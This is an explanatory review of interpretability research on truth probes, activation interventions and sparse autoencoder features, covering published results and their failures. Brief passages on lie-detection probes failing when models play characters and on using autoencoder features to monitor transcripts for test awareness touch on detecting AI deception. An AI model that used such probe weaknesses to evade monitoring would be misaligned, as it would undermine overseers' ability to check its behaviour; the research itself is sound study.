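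Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had been trained on most of the datasets. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each test question, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. This fits the idea that CCS finds what a model has stored, but the evidence comes mainly from that one model, since the wrong answers barely affected most of the others.

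CCS sorts answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is "true". Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling was more accurate, so the score could not fall below 50%. CCS reached just 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model they tested that generates text word by word in the way chatbots do.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can be consistent in this way too. For example, a probe could assign *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 to every question with more than ten words, and the reverse to every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be 0, as low as for a perfect truth probe.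 The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it.

The experiments showed that training does find such solutions. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels had classified sentiment well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the modified ones. Many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, though others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

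A more realistic experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's position on companies only in general terms, and almost half the CCS probes still learned her opinion on questions about companies.

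The information about the reviews was still in the activations, but it was less prominent than the addition. The results overturn the claim that consistency singles out knowledge. CCS still works on the original datasets, but the consistency requirement probably contributes little to that success. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis in which a simpler method was 97% to 98% as effective. That method takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalisation step to keep other prominent features from interfering, but truth may still not be the most prominent feature that remains.

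### What "not" does to a truth probe

A probe trained on labelled true and false statements can still fail when statements are negated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. On a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, the probe classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer, after training only on other topics. When they negated some of the statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

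A score below 50% means that the probe gets most negated statements wrong. One explanation is that it responds partly to whether the words are associated with each other. Suppose a model stores truth as *t* and association as *a*, each either 1 or −1. In plain statements the two always agree, so a probe can use either to classify them. If association is more prominent, the probe might compute *t* + 2*a*, which gives 3 for true plain statements and −3 for false ones. In "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", *t* is −1 and *a* is 1, so the result is 1 and the probe classifies the statement as true. It would misclassify every negated statement in this way, despite classifying every plain one correctly.

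CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs of statements and their negations. It achieved a low loss, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe had learned to detect "not", despite the step meant to prevent this. In the last layer, it gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

They also raised a problem that better data may not solve. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to check and found in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" instead of "true" would pass every test on such data.

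### Causal evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler data in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They wrote short statements about cities, Spanish words and the size of numbers, together with negated or reversed versions, and ran them through three Llama 2 models. They defined the truth direction as the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words.

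The truth probes must respond to something besides how probable a text is. In the largest model, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 among plain statements about cities. But the correlation was −0.89 among negated statements about Spanish words, because the model gives the true translation a high probability even after "does not mean". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely endings from unlikely ones, using text that was neither true nor false. These probes did worse than guessing on some of the truth datasets.

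*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published probes with classifiers that saw only the wording of the statements. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated statements about Spanish words, the wording-only classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99, so wording does not explain that transfer. Transfer was much worse when a probe was trained only on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". It scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the wording-only score of 0.00, and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A large first number makes a "larger than" statement more likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement less likely, and the probe on the smaller model may have learned little more than that.

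For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark showed the models two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and then a third to label. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. The effect is

(change in the model's preference for "TRUE") / (normal gap in that preference between true and false statements).

Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the difference for false statements from −0.8 to 0.48, the effect is 1.28 / 1.6 = 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

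| Source of the direction | False to true, 13 billion | True to false, 13 billion | False to true, 70 billion | True to false, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Trained linear probe, same data | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS, same data | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

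The first three directions classify the translations about equally well but differ greatly in their effects, as the sentiment directions did. The large effects of the best truth direction are good evidence that it can control how the model labels a statement, even on a topic that was not used to find it.

The intervention experiments are weaker evidence that the direction stands for truth. The direction for likely text is a poor truth detector, yet it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the translations tested. Repeating the test on negated statements, where true statements aren't reliably the probable ones, would be more informative. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

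Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one reason why a model might develop such a direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, distinguishing the two kinds of text helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

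### How far the direction generalises

In capable models, a direction fitted to plain factual statements now seems to work on new topics and on negated and combined statements. It seems less reliable on answers to questions, and it often fails on statements that take several steps to check. Its results can also change with the surrounding text.

The failure on negation depends on both the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They measured the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is fully reversed. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the probes did no better than guessing on any topic. They beat guessing on four topics in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and on all six in the 70-billion-parameter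 model trained to follow instructions. Counting anything above 0.5 as a success sets a low bar, but the trend supports Bao, Zhang and colleagues' view that Levinstein and Herrmann's result is partly due to the model used. On one topic, probes scored 1.0 in a trained 8-billion-parameter model but only 0.50 to 0.58 in one with random weights, so the probes weren't creating the direction.

According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth takes up two dimensions, with one direction that works for all statements and another that reverses for negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced both directions through the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. The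 two directions were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated by the middle layers. A probe trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 0 on their negations in layers 4 to 10, but did well in later layers. Two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions about negation if they choose different layers.

Harder statements caused more lasting failures. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as one claiming that "exactly 2" of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on two-city lists, which a model can check without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Some of these failures may occur because the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters,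 can't work out the answers. This can't fully explain the failure on five-city lists, because another probe did much better on the same activations. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed.

Bao and colleagues tested a probe of this kind, trained only on short statements, on trivia answers sampled from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Of these answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so it is useful for filtering answers but unreliable for assessing any single one.

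A small change in the prompt can alter the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement, though directions for differently worded instructions were similar to one another. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth directions are sensitive to context, so a premise placed before a statement can change the probe's output for that statement. The new output may correctly reflect what follows from the premise, but this sensitivity makes the probe a poor measure of fixed beliefs. Lie-detection probes have a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight and found that many failed when models played characters with false beliefs.

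A failed probe doesn't prove that the truth is missing from the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes training data in which truth can't be told apart from the answer the context prescribes. A probe trained on such data can fail on other data, even though another linear probe could recover the truth.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general truth directions and narrower ones for particular kinds of truth, which would explain why some probes transfer widely while others fail badly. In its causal experiments, the narrower directions worked better than the general ones. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) replace the true-or-false classifier with one that has more than two categories. The claim of a single, universal truth direction now covers only simple facts, in the right layers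 of capable models.

### When a successful swap misleads

If changing a direction changes the model's answer, that is usually better evidence than a probe that the model uses the direction. But Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that the answer can also change when the direction is in a part of the model that plays no role in the task.

Suppose a model must output 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It uses a signal *s* that bypasses one layer. That layer has two neurons, with activations *u* and *d*, and the model's output is *s* + 2*d*. The first neuron copies *s* but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but *d* is 0 for every statement. The layer's activations (*u*, *d*) are therefore (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one.

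Now take the direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two neurons. A researcher processes a false statement but replaces its score on *v* with the score of a true one:

1. The true statement scores 0.71 on *v* and the false one scores −0.71, a difference of 1.42.
2. Adding 1.42 times *v* to (−1, 0) gives roughly (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).
3. The second neuron is now at 1, so the output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1.

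The swap looks like a complete success, although the model never used this layer to represent truth. It works because *v* combines two neurons, the first of which varies with truth but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but normally stays constant. Swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the output, and neither does replacing the whole layer's activations with (1, 0). Using the difference of averages would avoid the mistake in this example, because that difference lies entirely along the first neuron and a swap along it would have no effect. The risk is greatest for methods that search for whichever direction changes the output most.

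Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model uses the order of the names. They searched for a direction for this order in the residual stream, which carries the signal, and in an MLP layer outside the known route. They then swapped scores between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

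| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% (a slight gain) | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The MLP direction behaves much like *v* in the example. Its effect is moderate and mostly disappears when the part that later layers ignore is removed, and swapping the whole layer doesn't reproduce the effect. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal. The misleading swap reversed few answers, so a researcher who looked only at final answers might not have been misled.

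The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact can work in a layer that doesn't store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap along one direction is equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights, and such an edit can also activate a normally inactive pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

In 2024 Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper. The reply argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it may reject directions that both sides consider genuine. It also attributed the examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the search. The original paper partly supports this second point, since it suggests that the effect is strongest when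 the search overfits a small dataset.

The reply doesn't refute the calculation showing that a swap can activate a pathway that is silent on normal inputs. The two sides disagree about when that makes an explanation wrong. A successful swap doesn't prove a direction's role, but swaps remain useful when researchers also replace the whole component and test on new kinds of input.

### The Othello board

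Most revisions have weakened a claim about a direction, but one well-known revision strengthened the case for one. In 2022 Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while the best nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

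A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. Linear probes then decoded the board state almost perfectly. The new labels suit the model's task better because it predicts moves for both players in turn, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move.

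The colour labels had made a simple representation seem complicated. Suppose the model stores *m* = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and *n* = 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A black disc is then at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white one at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, but a nonlinear probe can in effect multiply *m* by *n*, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. With the new "mine" and "yours" labels, a probe needs only *m*. Truth and association are related in the same way, since they match in plain statements and are opposite in negated ones, so a linear probe can also struggle there if it is trained to find one when the model stores the other.

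Nanda and colleagues also altered the activations along the new directions to change discs from "mine" to "yours", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Their results uphold the claim that the model represents the board, with causal evidence, but overturn the claim that this representation is nonlinear. A linear probe can therefore fail because of the labels the researcher chose rather than the way the model stores the information.

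## Features found by sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher has thought of and labelled. Since 2023 many researchers have instead used sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions from a model's activations without any labels. They hoped each direction would have a single meaning, unlike most neurons.

### From neurons to a learned list

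In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models in which very few neurons, in the extreme case only one, could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

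A model with a single on-off neuron shows why training can favour a neuron with two meanings. Suppose the training text contains four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by a different word. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the right word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can give the right word a probability of 1 after A but only 1/3 after the other patterns, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the probability is 1/2 after every pattern, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

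Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and looked for better directions after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took the same approach. Superposition helps a model only if its features are rarely active together, so each list of activations should be a sum of just a few directions. An algorithm can search for directions that meet this condition.

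### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations *x* for one token at one place in the model. Its encoder computes a number for every feature *i*, and its decoder uses these numbers to rebuild *x*:

encoder: *f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

decoder: *x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ holds the feature's reading weights, *b*ᵢ sets its threshold, *d*ᵢ is its direction and *c* is a constant. The full set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training minimises the average of

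loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖,

where ‖ ‖ means length. The first term penalises mistakes in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero. This is the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They included the length of *d*ᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

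Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the reading weights are the same numbers, and *b* and *c* are zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for the first feature and −1 for each of the others, which becomes 0, so the decoder returns (2, 0). If the first two features are present, each at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.74). The encoder computes only 1 for each of them, so the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), half the correct values.

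The training loss for a sparse autoencoder rewards only accurate reconstruction of the model's activations with little feature activity. Researchers therefore have to test afterwards whether the learned directions make sense to people and whether the model uses them.

### The Arabic feature

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations and mostly examined one with 4,096. They ran their most thorough tests on features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. They acknowledged choosing these because a program can check for them.

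Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. The feature is therefore over 3,000 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other token. For the best butterfly unit in AlexNet, the equivalent ratio was at least 11. The Arabic feature is more precise when its activation is stronger, with Arabic making up 25% of the weakest activations and 98% of those above 5.

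The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text. Its correlation with the output of a program that scores text as Arabic was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature was active on exactly those tokens.

Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Fixing it at its highest value changed how the model continued a list of numbers, in a way that fitted the label. The autoencoder is trained without information about what later layers do with the activations, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the direction. A dictionary for a second model, trained from different random weights, had a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original feature.

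For these selected features, the discoverers' own tests support both a detector claim and a causal claim. There is less evidence about typical features. One researcher rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, and found the features much easier to interpret. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, the model lost 21% of the layer's contribution to its predictions, so the 4,096 features leave out something the model uses.

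### The Golden Gate Bridge and code errors

Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. About 65% of the largest dictionary's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

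A program can't easily check for abstract concepts, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (the text is irrelevant) to 3 (the description fits the text cleanly). The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks.

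These ratings measure how often the feature is right when it is active, but not how often it misses the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that the team had trouble measuring misses. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature was strongly active in all of them. The half of the detector claim that concerns misses remains almost untested.

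The team examined a "code error" feature more closely. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other invalid operations, so "typos in code" would have been too narrow a label. When they set the feature to three times its highest normal value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times that value, the model ignored a real error and gave the output the corrected code would have produced.

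With an "addition" feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and answered 3. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

The researchers named the features based on the texts that activate them, and the names then predicted the effects of intervening on the features in texts where they were inactive. This is good evidence for the causal claim. However, all these interventions pushed features far beyond their normal range, so they don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments because they don't have access to the model's activations, so the claims about these particular features haven't been independently tested.

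### A replication with coffee

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried the same kinds of test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an openly available model. They used existing autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, for all 32 layers, and feature descriptions written by another language model.

Ronge and colleagues confirmed the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to English words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and to mentions of coffee in German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from ones about physics or beetles to ones about cappuccino. Turning the feature up changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from "a margarita" to "coffee". Turning it down stopped the model from mentioning coffee in a sentence that called for it. They also found features for sadness,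 lists and hypothetical statements whose activations and effects both matched the features' descriptions.

Other features were less well behaved:

| Description of the feature | What it did |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Responded to the word fragment "coff", including in "coffin"; turned down, it made the model write "casket" instead |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
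| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also responded to exposure in photography |
| Tennis | Changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | Produced coffee at strength 5, but tea first at strengths 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength tested |
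| Climate change | Was active on more than 96% of all tokens |

The first three rows show errors in the descriptions more than in the features. The "coff" feature, for instance, responds to a fragment and also controls it, so it is consistent but misnamed. The tennis result may mean little, because each setting had only a short sampled continuation, and a slight disturbance could switch the model from one popular sport to another before the feature was strong enough to produce tennis. The pigeon result is harder to explain this way, because it stayed the same at strengths of 2, 5 and 10.

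Layer 18 alone had five features whose descriptions mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each description, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés, and compared how strongly the features responded. The feature with the matching description responded most strongly in only two of the five groups of terms. Someone who wanted to control one aspect of coffee could not have relied on the descriptions to choose the right feature.

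The researchers looked for problems and reported examples, so their results don't show how common bad features are. Their dictionaries were also much smaller than Anthropic's. The replication supports the claim that autoencoders find some interpretable features that can steer a model. It also shows that an automatic description is not enough to establish what a feature responds to or does. Ronge and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the habit of naming features from their activations. They cite a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* reporting that an estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicts the effect of removing the feature much better than its activation does.

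### How much the dictionary changes

Dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, though they should contain roughly the same ones if each feature is a basic part of the model. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in a dictionary of 512 features, but three in a dictionary of 4,096: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for base64 that encodes readable text. The split between letters and digits reflects how the model's input is divided into tokens. Two digits in a row usually form a single token, so the model can predict that the token after a single digit is unlikely to start with another digit.

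The larger dictionary lacks the single base64 feature but has three new ones that together respond to roughly the same text. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where one San Francisco feature became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. Features can also merge, so the larger dictionary isn't simply a finer version of the smaller one. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model has clusters of similar "true features" and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues drew a less favourable conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

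The loss can also favor features that miss some of the inputs they appear to represent. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and the word "short" along perpendicular directions *s* and *t*, each of length 1. The activations for "short" are then *s* + *t*. With one feature for each direction, both are active and the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead pointed along *s* + *t*, which has a length of 1.41, it would reconstruct "short" perfectly by itself at a penalty of 1.41λ, and the S feature could stay off. The S feature would still activate on "sun" and "silver", so its top-activating examples would not show that it misses "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A Is for Absorption* (2025). The Arabic feature's failure to activate on "al-" may be a case of absorption or of ordinary splitting.

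The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from different starting weights and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. This is compatible with the high correlations Bricken and colleagues found between two models, because those were reported for a few very distinctive features. But it overturns the idea that one training run produces the definitive list of a model's concepts.

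Autoencoders also find features in models with randomised weights. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model at random and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and they could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders can find interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers too. Even a random network receives similar input every time the same word appears, so a feature with a clear set of top-activating examples may reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

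A statistical test can filter out features whose link to a task may be due to chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared 512 very active features in a small Pythia model with artificial copies that had similar correlations but no link to the sentiment of a sentence. The test selected 129 features, of which about a tenth are expected to be false positives. A feature can fail this test and still be real, because even a perfect feature for French would fail a test for sentiment in English reviews. The results therefore don't justify Enkhbayar's description of the 75% of features that weren't selected as noise or spurious correlations.

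### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder would score if it could not learn some of its parts. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They then trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- *Fixed decoder*: the directions *d*ᵢ are random and never change. The autoencoder can still learn when each feature is active.
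- *Fixed encoder*: the reading weights *e*ᵢ are random and never change. The autoencoder can still learn the thresholds and the directions.
- *Nearly fixed decoder*: the directions start out random and can move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

They included the third version because ordinary training seemed to change the directions little at first. After 5% of training, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

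The restricted versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones on three common tests. In the interpretability test, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the best restricted version and 90% for the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language. The restricted version scored 0.69 and the ordinary one 0.72. In the editing test, the researchers changed features to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan without changing its output about the language spoken in Paris. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

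These comparisons use whichever restricted version did best on each test. The separate scores for one common type of autoencoder are more informative:

| Version | Variation explained | Probing, best single feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

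The 0.69 for probing comes from the fixed decoder. Probing depends on when a feature is active, which this version can still learn, so the fixed encoder is the fairer baseline. It scored 0.64 on probing and did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The 0.73 for editing comes from the nearly fixed decoder, which still has plenty of room to learn. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the direction for any given concept. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with that concept. With fully random directions, the editing score fell to 0.55. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Learned directions scored clearly above that level,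 but fully random ones barely did.

Training seems to help, but much less than the high scores suggest. Over three models or layers, the ordinary autoencoders did significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The random baselines score high on probing partly because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of features, and some will match a concept by luck.

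### Recovering features that are known

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time. Some appeared about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. The dictionaries also had 3,200 entries, and a direction counted as found if its cosine similarity with some entry was at least 0.8.

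Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The frequencies were so unequal that the most common 9% of directions accounted for nearly 60% of all activity, so an autoencoder could reconstruct much of that activity while missing nearly all the rare directions. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a set number of active features per sample, found 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type found 3 of the 3,200.

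The artificial data leave out the correlations between real features, and Korznikov and colleagues expect that including them would make the task harder. The test may also be too hard in another respect, because it has one active direction for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every fourteen in the Gemma autoencoders with 160 active features. The test does show that good reconstruction is not evidence of a complete dictionary, but because of these differences, the 7% to 9% is not an estimate of how many real features an autoencoder finds.

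Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders, which seems right. A test that a random dictionary passes can't show that a learned dictionary is good, though the learned one may still be. The experiments don't contradict the Arabic feature's precision or the code-error feature's effects, which rest on different evidence. They do undermine claims that features are real when those claims rely on a high average score.

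Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also found problems with the metrics. Two of the six he audited could give lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. On the common version of the single-feature probing test, he found that a difference between two individual runs is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 can detect differences of 0.004.

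### Practical value

Researchers can test whether features help with a practical task without settling which features are real. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They expected features to help most when labelled data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. Features sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Features also helped reveal spurious correlations and poor data, but simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results.

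In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave research on them a lower priority. These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoder features for tasks that a probe trained on labelled data can do, but weaker evidence against using them to find behaviour that nobody has thought to label.

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to investigate models' behaviour. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important features that are active in it. These may indicate a broader tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use the features to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arises.

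The method is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's team has tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the averaged features were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, with a success rate of 74% compared with 95% for ordinary features. The team describes these results as preliminary.

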